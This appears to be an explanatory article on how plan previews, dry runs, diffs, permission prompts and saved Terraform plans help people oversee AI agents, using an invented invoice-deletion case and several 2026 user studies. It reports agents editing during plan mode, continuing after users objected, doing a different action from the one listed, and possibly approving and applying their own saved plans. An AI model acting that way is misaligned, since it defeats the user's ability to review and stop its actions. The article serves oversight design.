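# Plan previews and dry runs: whether they help people understand what an AI agent will do

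## What a plan preview, a dry run and a diff show

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by using tools, for example to run commands, edit files, send messages or operate other software. Many agents show the user a preview before they act, such as a list of steps or the changes they will make, and wait for approval. Software companies offer these previews so that people keep some control over the agent's work. It is harder to tell whether people do keep control, because a click on "approve" leaves the same log entry whether the person understood the action or did not read about it at all.

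A language model only produces text. To delete a file, it writes a request that names a tool and specifies how to use it. A program called the harness reads the request, carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then writes its next request. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes such a loop in OpenDev, an open-source coding agent that can run arbitrary commands and overwrite files. The harness can pause before carrying out a request so that a person can reject it. OpenDev has manual, semi-automatic and automatic approval settings.

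*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how builders equip agents, describes three common arrangements for when to involve a person. The harness may ask before every action that could matter. It may let the agent act and then show the results for inspection. Or it may let the agent run and ask only when a warning sign turns up, such as sensitive data or an irreversible step. In the second arrangement, the person sees the results too late to prevent them, though they may be able to undo them.

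Several tools let a user check an AI agent's actions before they take effect. A *plan preview* shows the user the steps an agent intends to take before it starts. A *dry run* computes and reports what an action would do without doing it. A *diff* shows exactly what an action would add, remove or change, compared with the current state. In *staged execution*, the agent carries out the action on a copy so that the user can inspect the real result before applying it. A *permission prompt* is a request to approve one action, such as a command or a message, just before the agent takes it. *Plan mode* lets an agent read and plan but not change anything until the user accepts the plan. A *trace*, by contrast, is a record of the steps an agent has already taken.

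A model writes a plan preview as it writes any other text, and nothing in that process works out what the later commands will do. A dry run or a diff comes from a program that has read the actual files. A permission prompt for a command shows the text that the harness is about to run, although the model wrote it.

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, part of the documentation for the coding agent Claude Code, describes when the agent needs the user's approval. In Manual mode, the program stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In plan mode, Claude reads files, runs commands to explore and writes a plan, while the program blocks edits until the user approves the plan, except in sessions where the user has made it possible to bypass permission checks. Once the plan is written, the user can send it back, rewrite it in a text editor, accept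 it and review each edit by hand, or accept it and switch to "auto mode", in which a second model checks actions in the user's place. With that last option, the user approves the plan once instead of approving every command, and may see nothing else before the work is finished.

Telling an agent not to make changes while it plans is a weak safeguard. Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) built a plan mode for Excel at Microsoft, described in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*. They first gave a single agent the instructions for both planning and execution, but it sometimes tried to edit the spreadsheet while planning. They then split the work between two agents and gave the planner no editing tools. OpenDev's plan mode also restricts the agent to read-only tools.

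### One deletion in four displays

Take an invented case. On 1 October 2026 a bookkeeper at a small firm asks an agent to delete invoice drafts older than a year. The firm keeps its invoices as small text files in a shared folder, `/srv/invoices`. Suppose that in each version below she sees one display and nothing else. The first is a plan preview:

1. Search the shared invoices folder and its subfolders.
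2. Find the files that are drafts.
3. Select the drafts older than a year.
4. Delete the selected files permanently.
5. Report the number of deletions.

She can catch the mistake in step 4 within seconds, because it says "permanently" and the office rule is to keep old papers in the recycle bin for a month first. The mistake in step 3 is harder to see. The step repeats her own phrase, "older than a year", which reads the same whether the agent goes by the date on the invoice or the date someone last saved the file. According to *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), the purpose of a plan preview is to show the intended workflow before anything consequential happens. Seeing the workflow lets a person spot a wrong approach, but often not a wrong detail.

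Now suppose she sees a permission prompt with the raw command:

```
find /srv/invoices -type f -name '*draft*' -mtime +365 -delete
```

`find` is a standard Unix program for locating files. The line resembles an example in *Deleting Files*, a page of GNU's manual for the program, that removes files unmodified for over 90 days. A person who reads such lines can now see which date the agent chose. According to *Age Ranges*, another page of the manual, `-mtime` counts whole 24-hour periods since the last modification and rounds down, so `+365` selects files unmodified for at least 366 days. The bookkeeper meant the invoice date. The command would delete an invoice she drafted in August 2025 for a job that ends in December 2026.

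The order of the words matters too. GNU warns that with `-delete` placed first, `find` will try to delete everything below the starting folder. A bookkeeper who does not know the program would see two nearly identical commands. Even an expert cannot tell from the command alone which files it will match, because that depends on what is in the folder.

For that she needs a dry run. If the agent replaces `-delete` with `-print`, the same search lists the files and leaves them alone. GNU's manual suggests this test before a real removal, with the `-depth` option added, since `-delete` switches that option on by itself. Here the list has 41 lines, among them these:

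```
/srv/invoices/drafts/2024-03-acme-draft.csv
/srv/invoices/drafts/2024-05-harbour-draft.csv
/srv/invoices/drafts/2025-08-lindqvist-draft.csv
/srv/invoices/issued/2024-11-overdraft-advice.csv
```

The last file is an issued invoice for advice about an overdraft, and the search matched it because "overdraft" contains "draft". The list makes this error easy to see, but it doesn't help with the Harbour file, whose name looks ordinary. The bookkeeper sent that invoice in May 2024 and forgot to rename the file.

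A diff would show her the contents, with a minus sign before each line that would disappear:

```
--- drafts/2024-05-harbour-draft.csv
+++ (no file)
-Customer,Harbour Cafe
-Amount,1840.00
-Status,sent 14 May 2024 and not yet paid
```

So the file is the firm's record of an unpaid debt. That line is hard to find, though, because at thirty lines a file the whole diff runs to 1,230 lines. The diff also covers only the files in this folder. Every night a program mirrors the folder to the accountant's computer, including deletions, and the diff doesn't show that her copies will be deleted too.

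Staged execution would show somewhat more. The agent would delete the files in a copy of the folder, and the bookkeeper could run her month-end report on the copy to see what is missing. But she wouldn't see what the accountant would lose, because the accountant's computer isn't connected to the copy.

A more exact display doesn't always make a mistake easier to spot. In the example, permanent deletion is the easiest mistake to spot in the plan, but the diff doesn't reveal it, because it looks the same whether the files are moved to the recycle bin or permanently deleted. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* also recommends that systems favour drafts, dry runs, recycle bins and staged execution wherever the task permits. A recycle bin would have helped with every mistake in the folder, including those the bookkeeper missed.

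### From make to Excel

Programmers had most of these displays long before there were agents. The Unix command `diff`, which compares files and reports the differences, dates from 1974. Feldman's *Make* (1978) described a program that works out which parts of a software project need rebuilding, with an option, `-n`, that prints the commands without executing them. Later, the file-copying program rsync offered a dry-run option, and Terraform, which sets up cloud infrastructure, offered a plan command. Plan modes arrived with coding agents, and Kumar and colleagues list Claude Code, VS Code's agent mode, Cursor and Cline among the tools that adopted one. *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, 2026) announced Google's version on 11 March 2026. It lets the agent read a project but modify no files except its own plans. Seven weeks later, Microsoft's *What's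 New in Excel (April 2026)* (2026) presented a plan mode for Copilot in Excel, the product that grew out of the prototype Kumar and colleagues had tested with 24 people. `make -n` derives its list from the same description file and file dates that a real run would use, so the two should agree unless something changes in between. Plan modes have no such calculation linking a model's written plan to the commands it later writes.

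### Four conditions

A preview can protect the bookkeeper only if it is accurate, she reads it, she understands it, and she can change or stop the action. If each of these conditions held nine times in ten, independently of the others, all four would hold about two times in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). But they are not independent. For example, the 1,230-line diff is more exact than the five-step plan, but she is much less likely to read all of it.

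A preview's accuracy depends partly on its *fidelity*, which is how closely it matches what the agent then does and what results. A stricter property is *binding*, a guarantee that the agent executes exactly the action the user saw and approved. A correct dry-run list can be wrong a minute later if someone saves a new file. GNU's manual describes a more serious case, which affects some older ways of writing the deletion command. An attacker who can rename folders during the search replaces one of them with a link to a system folder, and the command deletes the system's password file.

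A binding preview can set limits instead of listing each step. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026), an agent runs experiments on a laboratory instrument. The scientist first sees a card with the samples the agent may touch, the objective, the budget and a locked method, and approves it once. The software then checks every run against those limits without further approval, so the agent may do things within them that nobody previewed.

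Whether people read a preview depends in part on how many they have already seen, because people pay less attention to a prompt they see often, an effect called *habituation*. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) says that very frequent or hurried approval requests can lower the quality of review. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an investigation of how software practitioners handle agents' permissions, warns designers that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. If so, a tool that treats fifty approvals of a command as consent to the next one may be relying on approvals that the user mostly gave without looking.

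One remedy is to ask less often. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assumes that people cannot approve each action in a long chain, and calls for human decisions at defined points based on the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Under this approach, the agent would list the files in the invoice folder without asking but stop for approval before deleting anything.

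Understanding is the hardest of the four conditions to assess. Shape of AI's *Action plan*, an entry in a catalogue of interface designs, advises that users should be able to grasp a plan in a few seconds and expand individual steps for more detail. That is sensible, but a plan may be quick to grasp because it leaves out the hard part, as "older than a year" did. A fair test is whether the bookkeeper could say beforehand which files will be deleted.

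*Overreliance* is accepting a system's output when it is wrong, as the bookkeeper does when she approves a bad plan. Habituation can lead to it, but a plausible plan can also mislead an attentive person who is reading it for the first time. The opposite error is to distrust everything. *Calibrated trust* means trusting a plan or result when it is right and distrusting it when it is wrong. Measuring it requires both the share of good plans a reviewer approves and the *unsafe approval rate*, which is the share of harmful or forbidden proposals she approves. Suppose the bookkeeper reviews 100 plans, ten of which would destroy something the firm needs. If she approves them all, she is right 90 times, but her unsafe approval rate is 100%. If she refuses them all, that rate is zero, but the agent is useless to her. A reviewer with well-calibrated trust might approve 86 of the 90 good plans and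 one of the ten bad ones.

The last condition fails whenever the plan appears but the agent doesn't wait. Shape of AI distinguishes "advisory" plans, which the agent may display while it keeps working, from "contractual" ones, which the user must confirm first. Defaults also matter. According to Microsoft's *Get started with Copilot in Excel*, Copilot opens in a mode that edits the workbook directly, and users have to choose plan mode themselves. In the terminal, Claude Code normally starts in auto mode for Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team subscribers.

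*Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that users be able to either deny a single action or rule out a whole approach. If the bookkeeper rejects only the `find` command, the agent could propose a different command that deletes the same 41 files.

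## When checking a plan is worth the time

If the bookkeeper read every preview with care, she would waste much of that effort, because most of what an agent proposes is harmless or easy to put right. Decision theory offers a way to work out which previews deserve her time. The value of one review is the loss it can be expected to prevent, minus what the review costs:

V = p·d·L − c − (1 − p)·f·R

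Here p is the chance that the plan has a flaw, d is the chance that the reviewer catches a flaw if there is one, L is the loss she avoids by catching it, and c is the value of her reading time. In the last term, (1 − p) is the chance that the plan is sound, f is the chance that she refuses a sound plan by mistake, and R is the loss from that refusal. The review is worth the time if V is above zero.

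Suppose an agent shows a user two plans. One is to pay a supplier $8,000 by a bank transfer that can't be reversed, and the other is to search a folder for last year's contracts. The user's time costs $30 an hour. All the numbers are invented.

| | Payment | File search |
|---|---|---|
| p, chance of a flaw | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| d, chance of catching it | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| L, loss avoided | $8,000 | $1 (two minutes to search again) |
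| c, reading time | $1 (two minutes) | $0.25 (thirty seconds) |
| f, chance of refusing a sound plan | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| R, cost of that refusal | $10 | $1 |
| V, value of the review | about $78.50 | about −$0.25 |

The search plan is five times as likely as the payment plan to have a flaw, but even a reviewer who caught every flaw and never refused a sound plan would lose 15 cents by checking it. The payment review would be worth its cost even if she caught only one flaw in a hundred. Most of that difference comes from L. If the bank could reverse the transfer for a $20 fee, L would drop to $20 and the payment review would no longer be worth the two minutes it takes.

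This reasoning predates AI agents. In *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) weighed misses and false alarms, the consequences of each, and the prior chance of failure to decide whether a person or a machine should watch for faults. In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) gives a rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements. A result should go to a person only if q < 1 − r_H − c/L, where q is the chance that the software is right and r_H is the chance that an error remains after review. With the numbers above, the bookkeeper should review the payment if q is below about 0.99 and the search if q is below 0.70. The actual values are 0.98 and 0.90, so this rule gives the same answer as before, which is to review only the payment. The rule has no separate term for rejecting sound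 work, though Lonkar wants evaluators to count the correct results that reviewers change.

The other quantities are harder to estimate than the table suggests. L includes only what a refusal can still change. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026), which analyses when to stop a failing agent and restart it, shows that even perfect prediction of failure adds no successes if the restart can't succeed either, although stopping early may save money. The agent also has to obey the refusal. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures drawn from incidents, the most common intervention failure with less autonomous agents was that the agent continued after the user objected (25 of 42).

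Reading a plan takes the reader's time and can also delay other agents waiting for that person. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model one person who answers questions from several agents, so each answer delays the others. They prove that no ranking of the questions based on each agent separately is optimal. An agent with other work to do may be better off asking early, since the person can answer while it continues.

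Mistaken refusals seem to do little harm when they are rare. In an experiment with coding agents, *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) rejected correct work at random over a series of twenty requests. Rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered the completion rate by at most two points, but rejecting half removed most of the benefit of having a supervisor.

### How often to stop a long task

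The formula gives the value of a single review, but an agent could stop and ask at many points during a long task. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) used decision theory to decide when software should act and when it should involve the user, but only for one decision at a time. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to tasks with many steps, where one early mistake can spoil everything after it.

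The researchers first watched eight people supervise existing agents on five tasks, including booking a hotel, filling a grocery basket and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Participants checked every step of the first task but checked the other four only at the end. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end, but one participant said that doing the job by hand would be better if every step needed checking. The most common error was that the agent listed a different action from the one it carried out. In one case, it listed a click on 4 July, but the screenshot showed 9 July selected.

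Participants mostly dealt with errors in a pattern that Zhou and colleagues call Confirmation–Diagnosis–Correction–Redo (CDCR). In *confirmation*, the user compares the result with what she wanted. If something is wrong, she checks the steps in order from the beginning until she finds the first bad one (*diagnosis*). She then tells the agent how to fix it (*correction*), and the agent repeats the work from that step onwards (*redo*). All 40 trials included confirmation, 35 went on to diagnosis and 33 to correction.

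The scheduling model turns this pattern into expected time. Its inputs are the number of steps, the chance that the agent gets each step right, and the times needed to confirm a result, inspect one step, correct an error and redo a step. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i and the next check comes after step j. The expected time to finish the task is then:

```
T(i, j) = time to confirm at j
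        + P(no error in steps i+1 to j) × B(j)
        + sum over m from i+1 to j of
            P(first error is at step m) ×
            [inspect steps i+1 to m + correct step m
             + redo steps m to j + B(m−1)]
```

B(k) is the shortest expected time from a verified step k to the end. An algorithm starts at the last step, where there is always a check, and works backwards to find the best next check from each earlier step. The correction time doesn't affect that choice, because the user has to correct every error no matter when she finds it.

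In one example from Zhou and colleagues, a task has five steps with success chances of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85, and every confirmation, inspection and redo takes one unit of time. Once the user has verified step 1, the algorithm schedules checks after steps 2 and 3, then lets steps 4 and 5 run together. The algorithm spaces checks further apart when confirming takes longer, or when inspecting or redoing a step is quicker. In a 16-step image-editing task, it stops at nearly every step if the agent gets each one right 70% of the time or less, and only at the end if the rate is 99%. By this reasoning, better agents would need fewer checks, even if their remaining errors were more serious.

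### The experiment with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then tested the schedule on 48 people from a university community. A simulated agent with scripted mistakes did online shopping, edited images and played the cooking game Overcooked, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Each person did each kind of task twice, once with checks where the algorithm put them and once with a single check at the end. Each person also did one trial without an error.

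With intermediate checks, the average task took 228.86 seconds, 13.54% less than the 264.70 seconds it took with a single check at the end. The saving was 17.44% in shopping, 15.64% in Overcooked and 7.46% in image editing. Participants made more confirmations, but each took 38% less time because it covered fewer steps. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred intermediate checks and seven preferred the single check.

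The average combines very different results for early, middle and late errors. Intermediate checks cut task time by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but made tasks 4.5% slower when it came late. Six of the seven trials contained an error, so the experiment provides little evidence about agents that usually succeed, where many of the extra checks would find nothing.

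It also treats waiting as time lost to the user. The agent's execution took 78% of the time, and confirmation and diagnosis took 22%. Someone who can do other work while the agent runs would gain less from a shorter run, and would have to come back for every check. The experiment had no condition in which people approved a plan at the start or checked every step. In simulations, the schedule was only slightly faster than randomly placed checks at the best frequency, so the number of checks seems to matter more than their exact position.

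### Errors that appear only after the start

All the checks in the experiment came after the agent had done some of the work. Approving a plan before the start would probably not have caught any of the three kinds of scripted mistake. In shopping, the agent failed to replace an out-of-stock item. In image editing, it applied the wrong mask (the outline that marks what to remove), and in Overcooked, it went to the wrong ingredient dispenser. A plan to remove the lamp from the picture is correct, and the wrong outline doesn't exist until the agent draws it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes the same point about the specific values that an agent later passes to a tool. For these errors, d is zero at the start, however carefully the user reads the plan.

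Other errors are visible in a plan, as the permanent deletion of the invoice drafts was. Zhou and colleagues note that early errors often come from poorly communicated goals, and they suggest that agents present a structured plan for review before acting. Checking also saved the most time on early errors, so one approval at the start may well be worthwhile, though it can't replace the later checks.

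A later check can come too late. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that a checkpoint after a payment, a delivered message or a changed record "records consent too late". The $8,000 transfer is best checked after the agent has filled in the account number and the amount but before it sends the money. The scheduling model does not prioritize a check at that point because it measures only time, so a payment to the wrong account counts only as the seconds needed to make another one. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and propose, as future work, mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, regardless of how accurate the agent is thought to be.

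*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* would let developers relax approval requirements as an agent demonstrates reliability. For large payments, the agent would need a long record. With the figures in the table, reviewing the transfer is worth the time unless fewer than about one payment in 2,700 has a flaw. To be 95% confident of a rate that low, the firm would need roughly 8,000 payments in a row without a flaw. Lonkar formally makes the more general point that a run with no observed errors still leaves an upper bound on the risk that is above zero.

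### Whether a check reveals the error

The scheduling model assumes that users always learn whether the work so far is right when they check it. Wang and colleagues similarly assume that the person's answers are correct. In Zhou and colleagues' own first study, participants failed to identify an error in 5 of 40 trials. Two of these were hotel bookings where it was unclear what counted as an error, for example when the agent chose a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport. In the other three, all in Overcooked, people saw that the result was wrong but missed the first error because they had expected the agent to correct itself. Zhou and colleagues don't report how often the 48 people in the main experiment missed errors.

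*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. Participants missed small but consequential errors in the agent's trace. Their standards of correctness were also subjective and changed, which undermines a second assumption of the scheduling model, that every task has a clearly right or wrong result.

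A missed error also disrupts later checks. The model assumes that once the user passes a check, all earlier steps are correct, so any later diagnosis starts from that point. If she overlooks the wrong hotel date at the first check, she will look for the cause of later trouble only in the steps that followed.

People who check an agent's work can still miss flaws often. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a flaw the supplied tests did not detect. Participants fixed the flaw in 28 of 71 cases, with rates from 8% to 75% depending on the task. They checked something beyond the supplied tests in 65 cases, but only 35 cases included a targeted check that produced evidence capable of revealing the flaw. After missing a flaw, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases.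 Participants were reviewing finished code that they could run, so these rates may not apply to plan previews.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the flaw, and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time went into the repair, but the chance of catching a flaw probably depends partly on the time spent checking. For the transfer, five more minutes of reading would cost the bookkeeper $2.50, and would be worth $16 if they raised her chance of catching a flaw from 0.5 to 0.6.

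Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, assume that each review removes a fixed share of the error rather than all of it. If later reviews take more effort because there is more to read, the best schedule starts with frequent reviews, and the gaps between them never shrink. In their test on building web pages in ten stages, pages reviewed after stages 1, 3 and 6 scored 7.74 out of 10, against 6.58 for pages reviewed after stages 7, 8 and 9. When the task was to write literature reviews, early and late schedules scored about the same, but the late one required much more reading. The results support early checks, but they don't show how much a person would catch, because language models did both the reviewing and the judging.

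Even at 8%, the lowest catch rate Dissanayake and colleagues observed, reviewing the $8,000 transfer would be worth about $11 each time. The bookkeeper would be right to spend two minutes on it, though she would still approve 92 of every 100 flawed payments.

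## Whether the agent does what the preview showed

The two minutes the bookkeeper takes to check the transfer are useful only if the agent then makes the payment she approved. Testers can check this without studying users. To measure fidelity, they save the preview, let the agent run and compare the preview with what the agent did. To test binding, they change something between approval and execution, such as the account number, and see whether the software refuses to continue. The results depend heavily on whether the preview is a model's description of what it intends to do, a program's calculation of the effects from records, or a model's prediction of the effects.

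### Plans in words

A written plan influences an agent only as part of the text the model reads before each new request. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) measured how closely coding agents follow such a plan. They analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a harness for fixing bugs, with four models: GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. Most of the runs used 497 real bug reports from the SWE-bench Verified collection. The plans came from the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before its task, and no user had approved them. Each setting used the same plan for every bug.

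The standard plan has four phases. The agent finds the relevant code (navigation), writes a test that triggers the bug (reproduction), changes the code (patch) and tests the change (validation). Liu and colleagues compared it with seven alternatives:

| Plan setting | What happened |
|---|---|
| Standard plan | Models followed it to very different degrees |
| No plan | All four models fixed fewer bugs |
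| Reproduction removed | All four fixed fewer bugs, and two often reproduced the bug anyway |
| Validation removed | GPT-5 mini did much worse, DeepSeek-V3 slightly worse |
| Existing tests added at the start and end | DeepSeek-V3 did worse, while GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small changed little |
| Summary of changes added at the end | Little effect, except on DeepSeek-R1 |
| Patch moved before reproduction | Devstral-small still tended to reproduce the bug first |
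| Standard plan repeated every five steps | All four fixed more bugs |

A program assigned each action to a phase, and its labels agreed almost perfectly with those that two of the researchers gave to a sample of 320 actions. Liu and colleagues then combined three measures into a compliance score:

```
coverage   = planned phases that occurred / planned phases
order      = most phases that first occurred in the planned order
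             / planned phases
no extras  = planned phases / (planned phases + unplanned phases)
compliance = cube root of (coverage × order × no extras)
```

If an agent finds the code, patches it and submits the result without testing, it scores 0.5 for coverage, 0.5 for order and 1 for no extras. Its compliance score is about 0.63, although it skipped half the plan. An agent that completes all four phases in order but edits the wrong file scores 1. The measure is therefore more lenient than a user would want for a preview.

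Even so, compliance was often well below 1. With the plan repeated every five steps, Devstral-small scored about 0.92, DeepSeek-V3 about 0.84 and GPT-5 mini about 0.76. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.71 on the bugs it fixed and 0.42 on the others. Devstral-small lost points mainly for adding phases, such as running the project's existing tests, while DeepSeek-V3 rarely added phases but often omitted them. Some of DeepSeek-R1's low scores came from malformed tool requests. It wrote these in 349 runs when the plan lacked the reproduction phase, and repeated errors eventually ended those runs.

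Departing from the plan was sometimes sensible. GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing easy bugs and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. Liu and colleagues therefore advise against training agents for maximum compliance. But if a user had approved the plan, even a sensible departure would make the preview wrong, and the user could not tell it from a harmful one unless the agent stopped to explain.

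These results may not carry over to a plan that an agent writes for one task and a user approves. Such a plan is probably closer to how the model usually works, and Liu and colleagues found that plans like that worked best. The agent may be most likely to depart from the plan where the user has edited it. Devstral-small kept to its usual order when the instructions reversed it, and an agent might do the same when a user reorders its steps. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

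A plan can also fail because it doesn't match how the software works. *R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested plans that three models wrote for tasks on websites and desktop computers. Only 50% to 65% of the plans matched the procedures in the software's tutorials. When the models could consult tutorials, the figure rose to between 85% and 95%, though this is partly to be expected because the grading used tutorials too. The usual grader was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was also one of the three models tested and got the highest scores.

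### Effects computed from records

Terraform, HashiCorp's cloud infrastructure program, computes its preview using a *configuration* and a *state*. The configuration is a text in which the user describes the servers, databases and networks she wants. The state records which real object belongs to each entry in the configuration. In an example from HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State*, a server is named `foo` in the configuration and `i-abcd1234` at the cloud provider. Terraform can match the two names only because the state links them.

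HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* describes how Terraform makes a plan:

1. It looks up the existing objects in its state and brings the record of their settings up to date.
2. It compares the configuration with that record and notes the differences.
3. It proposes the actions that would make the real objects match the configuration.

A dry run can reveal effects that a plan in words would probably miss. In HashiCorp's tutorial *Create a Terraform plan*, the user changes one secret key. Terraform can't update the object that depends on the key, so it has to delete the object and create a new one. The preview shows "1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy", whereas an agent might have written "update the secret key". Terraform also marks values it can't compute yet. A new server has no identifier until the provider creates it, so the preview shows "known after apply" in place of the identifier.

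If the state file is missing, Terraform's plan is wrong. Suppose a firm runs five servers and loses the file. Terraform checks only objects listed in the state, so it has nothing to look up. It then compares the configuration, which lists five servers, with its empty record and proposes to create all five. KodeKloud, a training company, uses this example and warns that applying the plan would produce duplicates.

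The preview would end with "5 to add, 0 to change, 0 to destroy", exactly as it would for a new project, and the "0 to destroy" looks reassuring. To catch the mistake, the reviewer has to know that the servers already exist. A missing state file also contributed to the DataTalks.Club deletion, discussed later.

Terraform's preview can be wrong if Terraform doesn't first look up the current state of each object. Each lookup takes hundreds of milliseconds, so firms with many objects often turn lookups off with the option `-refresh=false`. Terraform then relies on its saved record, which may be outdated. If a colleague has deleted a server by hand, both the configuration and the saved record still list it, so the preview shows no change. HashiCorp warns that this option can produce an "incomplete or incorrect plan".

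Terraform can also go wrong when it does check what exists. A HashiCorp support page describes plans that propose to create objects that already exist, because the plug-in lacks permission to read them. And Terraform doesn't report every outside change it finds. According to IBM, newer versions print the note "Objects have changed outside of Terraform" only when the changes relate directly to something the plan would modify. This makes the preview shorter, but a reviewer may not learn that someone has been changing other parts of the system by hand.

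### Tying the approval to the action

HashiCorp calls an unsaved plan "speculative" and tells users to check again before applying it, because other changes in the meantime may alter its effect. If they later run the apply command without a saved plan, Terraform computes a new one. It normally shows this plan and asks for approval, but with the option `-auto-approve` it applies the plan without waiting for approval. The changes it makes on Tuesday may therefore differ from those a manager approved in Monday's preview.

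A saved plan closes most of this gap:

```
terraform plan -out=tfplan
terraform show tfplan
terraform apply tfplan
```

The first command computes the plan and saves it to a file, the second prints it for a reviewer, and the third carries out only the changes in the file. The file holds the configuration, the input values and the planned changes. According to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*, the user can't add planning options at the last step, because the file already contains the final decisions.

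Terraform also rejects a saved plan if the state has changed since the plan was created. kansberry asked how the program detects this in *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"* (2023), a thread on HashiCorp's forum, and a user called apparentlymart explained. Each series of state records has an identifier called the *lineage*, and each new record in the series gets a higher *serial* number. The saved plan contains both values, and both must match the latest record when the user applies the plan. If the plan has serial 57 and a colleague's change has since produced record 58, Terraform stops with an error.

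This check compares two records without inspecting the real servers. If the colleague resizes a server on the provider's website, the serial stays at 57 and the check passes. Binding therefore guarantees which actions Terraform will attempt, but the result can still differ from what the reviewer expected.

Binding also doesn't guarantee that a person approved the plan. Terraform runs a saved plan without a confirmation prompt, because it treats passing the file as approval. An agent with terminal access could run all three commands itself and leave a record that looks just like a careful review. To prevent this, the harness would have to block the third command until a person approved it. That person should read the printout of the saved file, since an agent's summary would be more model-written text.

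Binding is harder when an agent works by clicking on a screen. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in which one model proposes an action in words, such as clicking the red button, and a second model turns the words into a position on the screen. A user who approved the words would not have approved the position. The page may also change while she reads. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* warns that even a short delay can lead to a "time-of-check/time-of-use failure", in which something changes between the check and the agent's action. A binding prompt for a click would at least have to confirm that the same button is still in the same place.

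### Effects that a model predicts

Most programs have no equivalent of Terraform's plan command, but a model can predict what an action would do. ToolEmu (2024) was an early example of a related idea. It used a language model to simulate an agent's tools and make up their replies, so researchers could look for dangerous behaviour without giving the agent a real mailbox or bank account. Invented replies are useful for such tests but make a poor preview. The bookkeeper needs to know what is in her own invoice folder, and a model that hasn't read it can only make up plausible contents.

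Newer systems start from the agent's current screen. A *world model* predicts the next situation from the present one and a proposed action. Mei and colleagues gave three general-purpose language models a screen, an action and two possible next screens. The models chose the right one 77%, 81% and 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A preview requires the model to write the prediction itself, which is harder than choosing between two options.

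*Right Screen, Wrong Transition* (2026) tests a model trained on 1.85 million screen changes. The model predicts a numerical summary of the next screen, and the test ranks about 100 real screens by how closely they match it. The correct screen ranked first 68.3% of the time, compared with 44.6% for a simpler method that finds the most similar action in the training data and reuses its outcome. The model's predictions are clearly informative, but in almost a third of cases another screen matched better.

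Most of a screen stays the same after one click, so a model could score well on many of these measures by copying the current screen. *Right Screen, Wrong Transition* tests for this and reports that its model does predict the changes. Even so, a predicted screen could be almost entirely right and still omit a line the user needs, such as "1,200 recipients".

A list of numbers is no use to a person as a preview. *Computer-Using World Model* (2026) comes closer to something people could read. For a proposed action in Microsoft Office, it first describes what will change and then draws the next screen. Its developers built it to help agents compare actions, and agents that used it made better decisions across a range of Office tasks. This result doesn't show whether the descriptions would help a person.

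Errors also build up over several steps. If each prediction were right 86% of the time and the errors were independent, ten in a row would all be right only about 22% of the time. *GUI-CC* (2026) tests for this by checking whether a real sequence of actions can still be carried out on the predicted screens. For example, the first action might open a menu and the second might click "Export". If the predicted menu has no "Export", the sequence can't continue, however realistic the menu looks. Most earlier tests scored one step at a time and would have missed this.

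*Agentic World Modeling* (2026) points out that when an agent calls a tool, it often changes something it can't observe directly, such as a record in a database. Even a perfect prediction of the next screen wouldn't show that change, just as the diff of the invoice folder didn't show the loss of the accountant's copies.

### What staged execution can and can't rehearse

Instead of predicting an action's effect, a system can try the action on a copy. Nguyen and colleagues did this to find out how much a perfect prediction would help an agent. Their agent proposed three actions at each step, and a second model, the judge, picked one. In some runs, the researchers saved the state of the virtual machine (a simulated computer), tried each action for one to three steps, recorded the real screens and reset the machine. They then showed the judge those screens before it chose.

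In completed tasks, fewer than 1% of the copies' states differed from the live run, mostly because the colours or advertisements on web pages had changed. But the real screens helped little when the judge also had a tutorial for the task. With one mid-sized model and up to 50 steps, the agent completed 57.4% of 360 tasks without the screens and between 57.5% and 58.0% with them. The screens did help when there was no tutorial. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the judge often couldn't tell from a screen whether the task was finished or on course. The result shows that an accurate preview can add little if its reader can't interpret it, but the judge was a language model, so people might do better or worse.

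Staged execution can give exact results for anything inside the copy, such as which files are gone, what a spreadsheet now adds up to and whether the software still passes its tests. It runs the program itself, so it needs no model of how the program works.

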